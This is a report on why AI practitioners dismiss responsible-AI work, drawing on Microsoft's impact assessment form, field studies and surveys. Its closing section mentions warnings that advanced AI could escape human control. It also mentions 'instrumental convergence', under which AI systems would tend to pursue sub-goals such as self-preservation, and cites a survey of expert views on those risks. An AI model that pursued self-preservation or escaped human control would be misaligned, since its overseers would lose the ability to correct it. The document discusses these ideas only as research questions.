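# Why AI practitioners dismiss responsible-AI work, and what changes their engagement

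## What responsible-AI work is and who is asked to do it

Responsible AI (RAI) is the effort to build AI systems that treat people fairly, work safely, respect privacy and leave a person accountable for the results. RAI work is what people building an AI system do to look for, measure and reduce the harm it may cause. For example, a team may test whether a hiring model rejects more women than men, or record where the model's training data came from. It may also complete an impact assessment, a form that lists who the system may affect, how it may harm them and what the team will do about it.

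Most people asked to do these tasks have no background in ethics or policy. They are practitioners, meaning the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who build and ship AI systems. Many of them have a low opinion of RAI work. Some of their reasons are good, but it is hard to judge any of them without knowing what the work involves.

### The form and the hospital

A good example is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), which the company wrote for its own product teams and then released to the public. A team first describes what it is building, where it will deploy the system, and which uses it is designing and testing for. For each use, the team lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system may affect, and the possible benefits and harms to each of them. It then fills in the fairness section.

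Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), the companion to the form, describes an imaginary team assessing a system that predicts how long each patient will stay in the hospital, so that staff can assign beds. The model was trained on one hospital's records of medical histories, types of surgery and past stays. When the team lists stakeholders, one member proposes patients as the end users, but a colleague objects that the end users are the staff, because they operate the system. The team drops past patients from the list because their records are anonymous and no new prediction can affect them. It splits the remaining patients into scheduled and emergency cases because the model may predict less accurately for emergency patients, some of whom arrive without a medical history.

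The fairness section has three goals, each with its own scope. Quality of service covers systems that might work better for some demographic groups than for others, where the builders could remedy the difference. Allocation covers systems that affect who gets resources or opportunities in fields such as finance, employment, housing and healthcare. The last goal concerns outputs that stereotype, demean or erase people, and it applies when a system describes or depicts people, cultures or society. Under each goal the team names the stakeholders affected, the groups it will give priority to and the way each group might suffer. Set out in those columns, Microsoft's hospital example comes to roughly this:

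| Fairness goal | Stakeholders | Groups given priority | How the group might be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of service | N/A | | |
| Allocation of resources and opportunities | Surgery patients | Patients from low-income backgrounds | Their past stays were short for financial reasons, so the model predicts short stays and they may lose access to a bed they need |
| Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | Surgery patients | People who are neither male nor female | If the system classifies everyone as male or female, it erases them |

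The entry on low-income patients shows what the exercise can achieve. The hospital's records are accurate, since these patients did leave early. A team that checked only whether the model reproduced the records would conclude that the model was good and stop there. To fill in this row, somebody has to ask why the stays were short. The imaginary team then commits to comparing the model's predictions for low-income patients with those for everyone else, and to reconsidering the design if it finds a gap.

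The other entries show how much the form leaves to judgment. The instructions tell teams to enter "N/A" when a goal does not apply. Microsoft does this for quality of service in the hospital case, without giving a reason. Yet predicting too short a stay for poor patients is arguably also a worse service to them, and the imaginary team itself considers quality of service when it later looks for a remedy, before deciding that allocation fits better. A team could also defend "N/A" on stereotyping, since the system outputs a number of days and does not describe anyone. Near the end of the form, the team must explain in a text box why any fairness goal does not apply, and reviewers sign off. At minimum, the PM (the product or program manager) verifies that the assessment is complete. That is easy to check, but reviewers have little beyond the text box to judge whether the team debated an "N/A"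 at length or not at all.

Microsoft has since redesigned the internal standard that the form supports, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2026. The 2022 form still helps explain the research, because *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment based on the form's goals for allocation and stereotyping.

### Specialists, champions and everyone else

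Few people do RAI work for a living. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analyzed 79 job postings and interviewed 14 people in such jobs. They found seven occupations: technical researcher, policy or social researcher, data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. (They use "practitioner" only for these specialists, but in this report it means anyone who builds or ships AI.) Even Microsoft, a large and early investor in responsible AI, reported in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that nearly 350 employees worked on it, only 129 of them full time. Rismani and Moon note that small and medium-sized firms often cannot hire specialists and rely on public guidance or outside consultants instead.

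Companies rely on champions, practitioners who promote responsible-AI work among their colleagues. Microsoft's champions do this on top of their full-time jobs, and the company says the emphasis is on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing." They help teams follow the prescribed practices, warn leaders about unintended harms and escalate sensitive cases. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated account of how the company governs its internal AI projects, managers say they chose "early adopters and enthusiasts" for the role.

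The engineers who fill in the forms were not selected that way. According to the same account, a team at Microsoft must register each new AI system in an internal tool during the design phase and name the champion who will review it. Before release, the team must document the data the system will use, potential harms and planned mitigations. The company's internal IT organization alone had more than 80 AI projects under way. Microsoft says its teams no longer see the assessments as a burden and now recognize their benefits. That may be true, but four of the six employees it quotes either run the program or serve as champions in it.

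Nahar and colleagues use "non-champions" for practitioners who encounter RAI tasks at work without prior motivation or a formal role in them. Their term "champions" covers both self-appointed advocates and people with formal, trained roles, so the distinction depends on motivation and mandate, not skill. They describe non-champions as the majority of practitioners. Microsoft's figures make that plausible, though they give no count.

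Researchers nonetheless spent years talking mostly to advocates of responsible AI (RAI), usually without intending to. Early on, individual advocates started most of companies' RAI work, so anyone who wanted to learn how a firm tested for fairness had to find the advocate. Rismani and Moon searched for people with relevant job titles, followed referrals and checked the author lists of AI ethics conferences. That method was right for a study of specialists, but it would not have found an engineer who considers RAI a nuisance. Invitations to RAI studies also appeal to people who already care about the subject.

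This matters most for tests of new tools. If the participants arrive motivated, a checklist may look effective when their motivation produced the result. Nahar and colleagues suspect that this happened in earlier evaluations, which did not control for motivation, but they cannot show it. For their own experiment, they advertised a study about evaluating machine-learning models in general. A screening survey asked respondents how useful they found several kinds of evaluation, including responsible-AI auditing. The researchers received 291 responses, removed the careless and fraudulent ones, and screened out people with a strong stated interest in responsible AI. They ended with 29 participants whose data they could use, five of whom turned out to be champions despite the screening.

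### Knowing about RAI and engaging with it

A person can be familiar with responsible AI (RAI) and still not act on it, so it helps to distinguish awareness, knowledge and attitude. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) defines awareness as recognizing that RAI exists, that it is important and that it matters to the organization. It defines knowledge as the skill and training to act on RAI, and attitude as how much a person values RAI against competing aims such as speed to market or model accuracy.

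A data scientist on the hospital project is aware if she knows that her employer cares about fairness. She has knowledge if she can work out whether the model underestimates the stays of poor patients by more than those of others. Her attitude shows in how she responds when the gap is real and fixing it would delay the release. Awareness has grown considerably since 2019, but this does not by itself improve knowledge or attitudes. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who knew that sex was a sensitive attribute and tried to remove bias by deleting that column from the data. In the hospital project, deleting the income column would fail because the short stays would still be in the records and the model would still learn from them.

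Engagement means thinking about the harms one's own system may do and acting on the result, rather than just completing the required step. Nahar and colleagues look for it in people who reflect critically on potential harms, weigh trade-offs and reconsider their own past projects. People can be aware of responsible AI and still engage with it very little. One participant, P3, rated it as important, but P3's description of past work gave little sign of follow-through. When asked to find possible harms in one of P3's own systems, P3 spent three minutes on the first fairness goal. For the second goal, the researchers supplied short invented accounts of harm as prompts, and P3 spent five minutes and produced nearly the same harms as before. P3 picked out the most relevant account and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it."

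This is limited evidence, since P3 is one person in a paid session of about an hour, and copying a good answer into a form is a sensible way to finish it. But P3 would have counted as a supporter in a survey question about the importance of RAI.

### What the evidence can support

Most of what researchers know about practitioners' views comes from interviews. Deng and colleagues found 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners published between 2018 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 ran surveys, and 26 held workshops, which averaged 12 people. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work, and two ran a controlled experiment. The literature therefore has many accounts of why people find responsible-AI work difficult or pointless, but very little on what would change their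 behavior.

The research is also concentrated in the West. Deng and colleagues report that 130 of the studies, about 80 percent, included participants from the United States, 62 included people from the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and nine included people from Asia. Elsewhere in the same review, they put the American share at about 38 percent and the British share at 14 percent. They do not reconcile the figures, but both sets show a Western concentration. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants or forecast hospital stays, so the findings may not apply to teams building generative AI.

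Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met their own criteria for inclusion. Three of them also worked on the study by Nahar and colleagues. These ties don't make the review wrong, but its agreement with that study is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

In interviews, practitioners can explain how a form looked to the people who had to fill it in, which question seemed absurd, and what a manager said when the deadline came. Log files don't record these details. But interviews cannot establish how common a view is, since 27 people who agreed to talk are not a representative sample of the industry, or what people do when no researcher is present. Nahar and colleagues sat in on meetings at a technology organization whose governance team had put real effort into templates and training. In the project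 meetings to which that team was invited, RAI came up once, in passing. Interviews with the governance team alone would have given a very different impression.

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good, is the problem that most directly affects the study of dismissive attitudes. Few people want to tell a university researcher that they do not care whether their product harms anyone. Only two of the 29 participants in the experiment openly dismissed RAI. Nahar and colleagues think that others who felt the same may have presented themselves as mild supporters, but their data cannot settle this. To limit the bias, they kept their prompts neutral and asked about past conduct as well as opinions. Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences (what people say they value) from revealed preferences (what their choices show). Asking about conduct only partly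 solves the problem, because participants still described it themselves.

The bias affects some kinds of interview evidence more than others. Praise for RAI work is easy to give, so it deserves less weight. Open dismissal goes against the speaker's interest, so it is good evidence that the view exists, and counting the people who voice it probably underestimates how many hold it. The reasons people give need more careful interpretation, because some who say they had no time may have thought the work didn't matter and given the more respectable reason.

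Practitioners who speak against responsible-AI work mostly complain that it is irrelevant to their system, hype, someone else's job, or paperwork.

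## The belief that responsible AI does not apply to one's own system

A practitioner can have no objection to responsible AI (RAI) and still consider it irrelevant to their own work. They may agree that a biased hiring tool is a serious matter but think, "I'm building something else." Nahar and colleagues encountered this belief in 2023, when they set out to help a technology organization improve its RAI templates, checklists and audits. They soon concluded that better templates would not help much, because most of the intended users did not see the point.

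### Inside one organization

The researchers watched three meetings of the governance team, which ran the organization's RAI program, and eight project meetings. They also sat in on four working sessions between a member of that team and a data scientist. They had two informal conversations with developers and interviewed two advocates from the governance team and three data scientists from different projects. In all, they observed about 22 hours of work and took more than 50 pages of notes.

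After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist directly about possible concerns, and the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project." A data scientist filling in a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and traced only the data sources she needed for her immediate task. A developer said she would use the responsible-AI assessment template only if the organization made it mandatory. Another team filled in its templates after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied.

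That reply is the most direct evidence that someone considered RAI irrelevant. Skipping a fairness section or filling in a template late is less direct evidence, because people may also do so when a client is waiting, and the project teams did treat RAI as less pressing than client deadlines. Nahar and colleagues do not describe the project, so readers cannot judge whether the data scientist was wrong, but the data scientist answered without any visible thought. Lack of help is an unlikely explanation, since the governance team coached people, explained the tasks and followed up.

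The study is limited to one organization, and the researchers could not record anything, so their notes summarize more than they quote. They attended only meetings and working sessions, so they would have missed concerns raised elsewhere, such as over lunch. The organization had also enlisted them to strengthen its RAI program, so they probably arrived expecting RAI to matter in most projects.

Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to 2022 in which some practitioners thought their work raised no RAI issues. But this belief is far from universal. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) cites research by Widder and colleagues in which software engineers identified a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist to prompt them.

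### The argument and its first premise

Nobody in the field study spelled out the reasoning behind the belief, but it probably runs like this:

1. RAI is about bias by race or gender in grave decisions, such as whom to hire or whom to jail.
2. My system makes no such decisions.
3. So RAI does not concern my system.

The conclusion would follow if both premises were true, but the first is too narrow. RAI also covers privacy, safety and security, and fairness itself is broader than the premise allows. In Microsoft's hospital example, the patients at risk of losing a bed had low incomes. When product managers interviewed for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) asked for a definition, the researchers gave one that mentioned neither race nor gender. That definition covered any system that performs differently for different groups in a way people may find undesirable.

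Still, the first premise is understandable, and practitioners could get it from the forms themselves. Microsoft's quality-of-service goal refers to people with different "demographic characteristics." Its allocation goal covers a short list of fields, such as finance and healthcare. An engineer who forecasts sales of garden furniture can correctly enter "N/A" for that goal, but would be wrong to conclude that RAI as a whole does not apply.

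Evidence also suggests that practitioners do not generally put race and gender first. Deng and colleagues found four studies that compared how practitioners rank RAI concerns. Privacy ranked first in all four, while fairness ranked high in two and lower in the others. This is evidence against the idea that practitioners equate RAI with bias.

One possible explanation is that these practitioners don't consider privacy part of RAI. In the early studies, practitioners raised privacy because of laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, and usually as an issue for software in general. A data scientist could therefore handle customer records carefully and still report no RAI concerns. In that case, the disagreement is partly about what the term covers, and whether someone does the work matters more than what the team calls it.

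### A forecaster, a code assistant and a spam filter

The second premise seems true of many systems at first. Three hypothetical examples of ordinary systems show what a practitioner may miss by not looking further.

A supermarket chain uses a model to predict how many units of each product a store will sell, and orders stock accordingly. The model learns from past sales, which understate demand whenever a shelf is empty. Suppose a store in a poor district could sell 40 packs of infant formula a week but receives 25. The records show 25 sales, the model predicts 25, and the chain sends 25 again. The model uses no data on race, gender or any individual customer, yet parents in that district keep finding the shelf empty. If the chain also plans shifts from the forecasts, a cashier can lose hours of pay because of an error. If it adds data from loyalty cards, it also has to consider privacy.

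Some practitioners already write fairness requirements for systems of this kind. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), researchers interviewed 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries. One of them, P22, who worked on smart-city applications, gave this requirement: "the model shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types." The supermarket could similarly require its model to predict sales consistently across all store types.

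A code assistant mainly raises questions of security and privacy. An assistant trained on public code, which is full of mistakes, can copy the same security hole into thousands of programs, whose users may not know where it came from. It can also reproduce a password or home address left in a public file. Programmers who write their comments in Portuguese may get worse suggestions than those who write in English. In the later experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participant P17 first dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to code generation, then granted that such a model can overfit to English.

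With a spam filter, the harm can hide in an average. Imagine a million wanted messages, 950,000 in English and 50,000 in Vietnamese. The filter wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the English messages and 2 percent of the Vietnamese ones:

- English: 950,000 × 0.001 = 950 lost messages
- Vietnamese: 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000 lost messages

The filter loses 1,950 wanted messages and handles 99.8 percent of wanted mail correctly. But people who write in Vietnamese lose messages 20 times as often as other people, and they account for only 5 percent of the mail but more than half of the losses. Most of those messages may be trivial, but one could be a job offer or a letter from a court. The filter also has to process private mail, so somebody should ask which employees can read the messages the company uses to improve it.

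A practitioner's quick "no concerns" is weak evidence that a system has no fairness problems, because someone asked without warning may well overlook them. Interviewers for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* asked product managers whether their team or customers had ever run into fairness problems, and follow-up questions sometimes led the managers to realize that they did have relevant experiences. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, participant P23 gave fuller answers after the interviewers explained what they meant by fairness, though P23 may partly have been repeating the explanation.

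### Familiar news stories

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage contributes to this belief. The best-known stories of AI harm involve biased hiring tools, predictive policing and software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In their view, practitioners who read many such stories come to think responsible AI is only about race and gender, so they overlook privacy or safety in their own projects. They also describe these practitioners as desensitized, with each new story making less of an impression.

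This is a conjecture, and they introduce it as one, but later in the paper they write that their field study "revealed" the desensitization. Nothing they report from the meetings supports the stronger wording, since they give no measure of how much news the data scientists read or of their reactions to it. A proper test would compare practitioners who follow such news with those who don't, or show people a series of stories and see whether their response weakens.

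Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* recruited participants without mentioning fairness, then asked what fairness meant to them. Twelve of the 26 talked about the quality or balance of the data and the accuracy of the results. Ten talked about the model's behavior, often mentioning attributes such as gender. Asked for examples from their own work, 13 described problems with data and only four described the effect of sensitive attributes. If the news had convinced practitioners that RAI is only about race and gender, more of them would probably have described sensitive attributes than data problems. But the question was about fairness rather than RAI, and many participants worked in countries where the famous American cases may be less familiar.

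Other findings suggest that publicity can get practitioners' attention. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners in the United States and Britain first became aware of RAI through company policies and public discussion. In the earlier studies, teams that tested for fairness at all often did so after a public incident, and some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities." People evidently pay attention when a scandal involves their own company's product. They may still be indifferent to scandals elsewhere, though these findings do not show that.

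Deng and colleagues also describe a 2023 comparison of American and Chinese practitioners. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. This contrast fits the idea that public debate influences which harms come to mind, although differences in politics and company culture could also explain it. The Americans' worry does not fit the idea that news coverage has numbed them. News coverage plausibly narrows people's idea of RAI, but there is much less reason to think it dulls their response.

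Another explanation, given by Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, is that ethical guidance is too abstract and too remote from particular fields for practitioners to relate it to their work. The researchers built a tool with a section on autonomous driving, but only nine people answered their survey about it, too few to show whether this explanation is right. A simpler explanation is that practitioners who name a concern usually have to do something about it.

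### Neutral tools and neutral data

Some practitioners reach the same conclusion because they regard technology as neutral. Ruster illustrates this view with the example of someone who makes a pipe and is not responsible if it eventually becomes a gun. Ruster draws on Widder and Nafus, who argued in 2023 that many machine-learning developers hardly picture the people on the other side of their software, only the other software it will connect to. Practitioners who believe a model has no social consequences of its own see nothing for an impact assessment to examine.

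The pipe argument has some force for general tools. People who write a list-sorting program cannot foresee most of its uses and could do little about them. The argument is weaker for the forecaster, the code assistant or the spam filter, because these can cause harm in the use they were built for, as when the filter blocks the Vietnamese job offer.

The builders also had to decide how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it. A strict setting blocks some mail people want, and a lenient one exposes them to fraud. Every setting does some of both, so the builders are distributing risk even if they never discuss it. Ruster cites a similar point by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that artifacts can have political qualities through the choices people make in designing them. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster called objectivity "a popular device for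 avoiding responsibility." That may describe some people's motives, but the choice of filter setting is a better argument against the claim of neutrality, because describing someone's motives does not refute their argument.

Other practitioners trust the data. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), P03 objected to correcting bias by adjusting weights by hand. P03 said this assumes that you know how to tune the system, which "basically goes against machine learning as such." P03 had discussed several ways to deal with biased data, so this was not a dismissal of fairness. The worry is also reasonable, because a weight set by hand may be little more than a guess. But leaving the weights alone also assumes that the data already represent everyone well enough.

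P23 went further in trusting data and said, "If data is fair, the model is fair in the pipeline." When asked for an example, P23 said a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80 percent. The spam filter would easily count as fair by that standard. Accurate records don't guarantee that a model is fair either, as Microsoft's hospital example showed.

Paying close attention to data is still useful. P5, an AI engineer in Ecuador, noticed that a dataset from the United States did not match Ecuador's Black population and that the model kept making mistakes on Black people. P5 found the problem by asking whom the data represented, which someone who assumes that data are neutral has no reason to ask.

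### When "not applicable" is a good answer

Practitioners who believe responsible AI does not apply to their own system are sometimes right. In *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases* (2020), seven of 11 interviewees at a technology company described models that did worse on some subgroups. These included marketing segments such as professional users and hobbyists, and one interviewee said that if the model got them wrong, "the marketing materials that you get might be less relevant." The study classed this as a performance problem with no fairness concern, which seems correct, since a hobbyist who receives a less relevant advertisement loses almost nothing.

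At the same company, however, a data scientist in behavioral advertising was uneasy because the team's algorithms could target people based on sensitive demographic information. Both systems served marketing, so practitioners cannot judge a system's risk from its field alone.

Requiring the same form for every system also wastes time. If a full assessment took each team two days, the more than 80 AI projects in Microsoft's internal IT organization would need over 160 team-days. Reviewers who spend time on trivial systems have less time for systems that deal with hospital beds, and people who have to fill in pages about a harmless product may learn to fill in every form without thinking. The EU's AI Act addresses this by tying obligations to tiers of risk. Still, somebody has to look at each system to decide whether it needs a closer look, so it makes sense to check every system briefly and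 do a longer review only if that check raises a concern.

To justify "not applicable," a team should be able to say whom the output affects, including people who never use the system, and what happens to them when it is wrong. It should have compared errors across the groups that matter for that system, whether these are languages, regions or sizes of store. It also needs to know what personal data the system holds and what other people do with its output. For a model that forecasts sales of birthday candles, a good answer might read:

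> The model orders candles for 300 stores. It uses weekly sales totals and no customer records. Its average error is 9 percent in small stores and 7 percent in large ones, and the worst likely result is an empty shelf for three days. Nobody uses the forecasts to plan shifts. We will review this answer if the chain adds other products or finds another use for the forecasts.

A team that already has the figures could write this in less than an hour. Unlike the instant reply in the field study, it gives a reviewer something to check, such as whether a store manager has started using the forecasts to plan shifts.

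The answer also includes the conditions under which it will stop being valid, which teams can easily forget. Ruster cites a study of start-ups in which developers had ethical concerns but set them aside because they were just "developing a prototype." A team can fairly postpone some of the work on a prototype it will throw away, but early versions often shape the final product. A system can also become riskier without any change to its code. If the supermarket starts using the candle model to order infant formula, the team has to repeat the assessment.

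## The charge that responsible AI is hype

A practitioner can accept that responsible AI (RAI) covers their system and still call it hype. The word can mean three things:

1. People exaggerate the harm that AI systems do.
2. Employers commit themselves to RAI for publicity and don't act on it.
3. RAI is a fashion that has produced nothing a product team can use.

A person can believe any one of these claims and reject the others. An engineer who has watched a model fail elderly patients may have no doubt that the harm is real and still regard her company's published principles as marketing. A fairness researcher may agree with her about the principles and want a bigger RAI team with the power to stop a release. A colleague may think the harm is real and the management sincere, but find the template useless. A lecture on biased hiring tools addresses only doubts about whether the harm is real.

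Survey results have the same ambiguity. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. About 5 percent named hype, slightly more than named bias. But the category covered exaggerated claims about AI in general, and one respondent complained that people "overhype it or else see it as an evil in and of itself." The figure therefore doesn't show how many researchers dismiss responsible AI.

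### Documented harms and possible ones

Practitioners who doubt claims of harm have a reasonable case. A team can fill an impact assessment with harms that have never happened, and news outlets favor the worst failures. An engineer whose system works well for nearly everyone may reasonably suspect that the famous examples are unrepresentative.

People who work on AI also tend to view it favorably. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87 percent of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an earlier official survey. But when the researchers picked from a list of negative effects, their top three were the same as the public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Evidently, people can view the technology favorably without denying its harms. The survey team analyzed only 4,260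 replies from 99,516 invitations, about 4 percent. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so the survey is weak evidence about product staff.

The best reply to sceptics is that some harms are documented. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, points to Gender Shades, the 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems and found disparities by gender and skin type. Witnesses have since cited the study before the US Congress. The AI Incident Database collects reports of real failures from many fields.

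A list of incidents shows that a kind of harm occurs, but not how often. Suppose a database holds 40 cases in which a lending model wrongly refused someone. That is 0.4 percent of decisions if such models made 10,000, but 0.00004 percent if they made 100 million. The true number of wrongful refusals may also be far above 40, because rejected applicants rarely learn that the model made a mistake. So neither advocates nor sceptics can judge how common a harm is from the length of the list.

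People can also use missing figures as an excuse to dismiss a harm. Widder interviewed a member of a community that makes realistic deepfakes (synthetic videos of real people). The member wanted an "objective" discussion of benefits and disadvantages. He accepted that about 90 percent of deepfakes were pornography, but said nobody knew how many users made the pornographic ones and that most of those didn't meet his community's technical standard. It is fair to ask how common a harm is, but he was treating an unknown number as a small one, and a poorly made deepfake still harms the woman it shows.

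Practitioners need to know what their own system does, and they can often measure that without settling how harmful AI is in general.

### Ethics washing

The charge of ethics washing is that an organization makes ethical commitments to improve its reputation or avoid regulation, with little effect on its products. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) traces this criticism to Elettra Bietti and others, who object to commitments that leave an organization's underlying priorities unchanged. There is good reason for the suspicion, since a company gets good publicity when it announces its principles, but they cost it money only if it later delays a product or gives up a sale.

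Many RAI researchers share the suspicion. Hladikova and colleagues report that ethicists often dismiss industry guidelines as attempts to steer the debate, and that some see corporate ethics as marketing that has little effect on decisions. Widder cites research by Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) on assumptions that constrain leading corporate ethics programs, including techno-solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technical fix. Gebru lost her job at Google while trying to publish a paper on the environmental harms and biases of increasingly large language models. Other companies have since cut ethics teams.

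These critics want more RAI work, with more authority behind it. Practitioners who cite ethics washing as a reason to skip a fairness test draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If management isn't serious about fairness, the team's own test may be the only one anybody runs. Practitioners have a point when the fix has to come from management, since even a careful assessment achieves little if nobody with authority will read it. But a team can often change a threshold or collect better data without management's approval.

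Responsible-AI work can still be useful when companies have mixed motives for doing it. A hospital that enforces handwashing because it fears lawsuits still reduces infections among its patients. Hladikova and colleagues suggest that companies may write guidelines partly in response to ethicists and public criticism. If so, the criticism works because companies want a good reputation. Employees can also quote a company's promise, even if it was insincere. Widder cites a study by Madaio and colleagues in which practitioners saw career risks in speaking up about fairness, but checklists could empower them to do so.

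Gaps between principles and products can also arise without bad faith. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They came from law enforcement, companies, research and organizations that support survivors. They broadly shared a social purpose, but some ethical concerns reached the design while people narrowed, postponed or dropped others. Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute this to profession, role and institution, which influence what problems people notice and can act on. For instance, an investigator may look first for evidence to support a prosecution, while a support worker thinks about the victim's safety.

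Eleven of the 14 participants came through professional contacts or referrals, and some worked for commercial firms, so the study can't rule out ordinary business motives. Its findings still make it plausible that committed people can leave the same gap that critics elsewhere attribute to publicity.

### From principles to tools

The complaint that RAI has no usable results best fits its early output. Hladikova and colleagues divide the history of AI ethics into three "moments." In the first, governments, companies and researchers published principles, mostly that AI should be beneficial, secure, respectful of human autonomy, fair and explainable. Few people object to any of these, and engineers can't test whether a system is "beneficial." Luke Munn's *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022) argues that such principles are too contested to mean much and carry no consequences for anyone who ignores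 them.

The anti-trafficking systems show that a principle may do little to settle a design decision. Developers can train a model to look for suspicious features in online advertisements. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite research showing that supposed signs of trafficking in escort advertisements also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, and that proposed signs of forced labor appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. The model may miss a victim if it ignores a real sign, or lead the police to someone who needed no rescue if it relies on a false one. "Be fair" and "avoid harm" support both using these signs and ignoring them. The developer needs estimates of both kinds of error, and probably advice from people who know the work being advertised.

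The second moment was supposed to provide practical help. Morley and colleagues matched 106 tools and methods to ethical principles and stages of development, and reported that most were very hard to use. When Hladikova and colleagues later reviewed the collection, they first had to remove the tools that were no longer available.

Their own tool belongs to the third moment, in which researchers adapt guidance to a particular industry. They designed it to make the guidance less abstract. The few people in autonomous driving who answered their survey found it relatable, but asked for more detail, precise instructions and examples, and often said that the language was still too high-level. So few replies are only anecdotal evidence, but they fit the sceptic's case well.

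Some RAI practices are already concrete, which is the best answer to the charge of hype. A model card is a short document that records what a model is for, how well it performs and where it may fail. A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. Widder notes that many practitioners see both as best practice. Comparing error rates between groups, as in the spam filter example, is even simpler if the team has the right data.

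A usable tool is not necessarily effective, however. A team may complete a model card in an hour and then ship the product it would have shipped anyway. Controlled experiments are rare, and one experiment with a professional code of ethics found no effect on developers' decisions. Hladikova and colleagues take encouragement from medicine, where broad ethical principles did become part of practice, but doctors have licensing bodies and a recognized duty to the patient, and most AI practitioners have neither. The third claim is therefore wrong about the field as a whole, but a narrower version holds up, namely that RAI has useful methods but little proof of how much harm they prevent.

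### Why practitioners accept numbers more readily

Some opponents say RAI is useless and also holds technology back. Widder cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) attacked "tech ethics" as an obstacle to progress. Widder asked which kinds of ethics work technologists treat as legitimate. The study draws on 75 interviews from 2021 to 2023 with developers, researchers, open-source contributors and activists, mostly in North America and Europe.

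Widder often asked people what work they found exciting and what they considered a chore. The most common chore was the paperwork for releasing a system, which included ethics questionnaires and often model cards. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for one product, and her colleagues then left them to her every time. Widder concludes that ethics work has lower status than building systems.

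Participants could raise the status of responsible-AI work by making it look more like engineering. One engineer disliked his organization's model card because the answers were "subjective" and another person might give different ones. His team was writing software to calculate as much of the card as possible, and he wasn't sure that the remaining questions needed a person. He was right to want consistency in an accuracy figure, but when the question is who might suffer from a model's mistakes, a colleague who gives a different answer may have thought of someone he missed.

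A woman of color who worked on virtual reality had much less success. The system showed white hands where she expected her own, so she asked for a choice of skin colors. She also asked for a way to operate the system with one hand. She cited papers on how diversity brings users back, then described her own experience. The company added neither option. Someone told her nobody had asked for it, and the company made the hands grey for everyone.

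"Nobody asked" is weak evidence about demand because it covers only people the company listens to. A customer who disliked the white hands may have returned the headset, and a person with one hand may never have bought it. Her complaint could have prompted the company to invite a dozen such people to try the product, and without that test it had no number to discuss.

Widder argues that RAI gains respect through measurement, to the disadvantage of people who speak from experience. The interviews support this contrast, with exceptions. One team building a body-scanning product tried it on themselves, grew comfortable discussing how it felt, and included a tutorial warning users that their results might shock them. The team welcomed personal experience, perhaps because it helped them please customers, which they already wanted to do. Widder also heard only one side of the virtual-reality dispute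 and does not say how often companies rejected such complaints.

The link to attacks like Andreessen's is weaker, because Widder did not compare attitudes before and after them. The preference for numbers is probably much older than the attacks, since the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who died in 1997, described AI laboratories where "real" work meant building systems. The attacks may still strengthen it, because people whose work is distrusted have good reason to present it in the form their critics respect.

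Widder proposes that practitioners keep measuring but adopt "humble technical practices," in which they state what their numbers leave out and direct readers to other sources of knowledge. A model card, for example, could name the groups the team did not test and then list the complaints the team received from them.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Some AI researchers instead use "hype" to describe warnings that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. Someone can dismiss these warnings and still care a great deal about fairness or privacy. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) rejects the talk of apocalypse because it draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons.

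Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. Only 21 percent had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism, but it could equally be that worried people read more about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship program that funded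 the survey.

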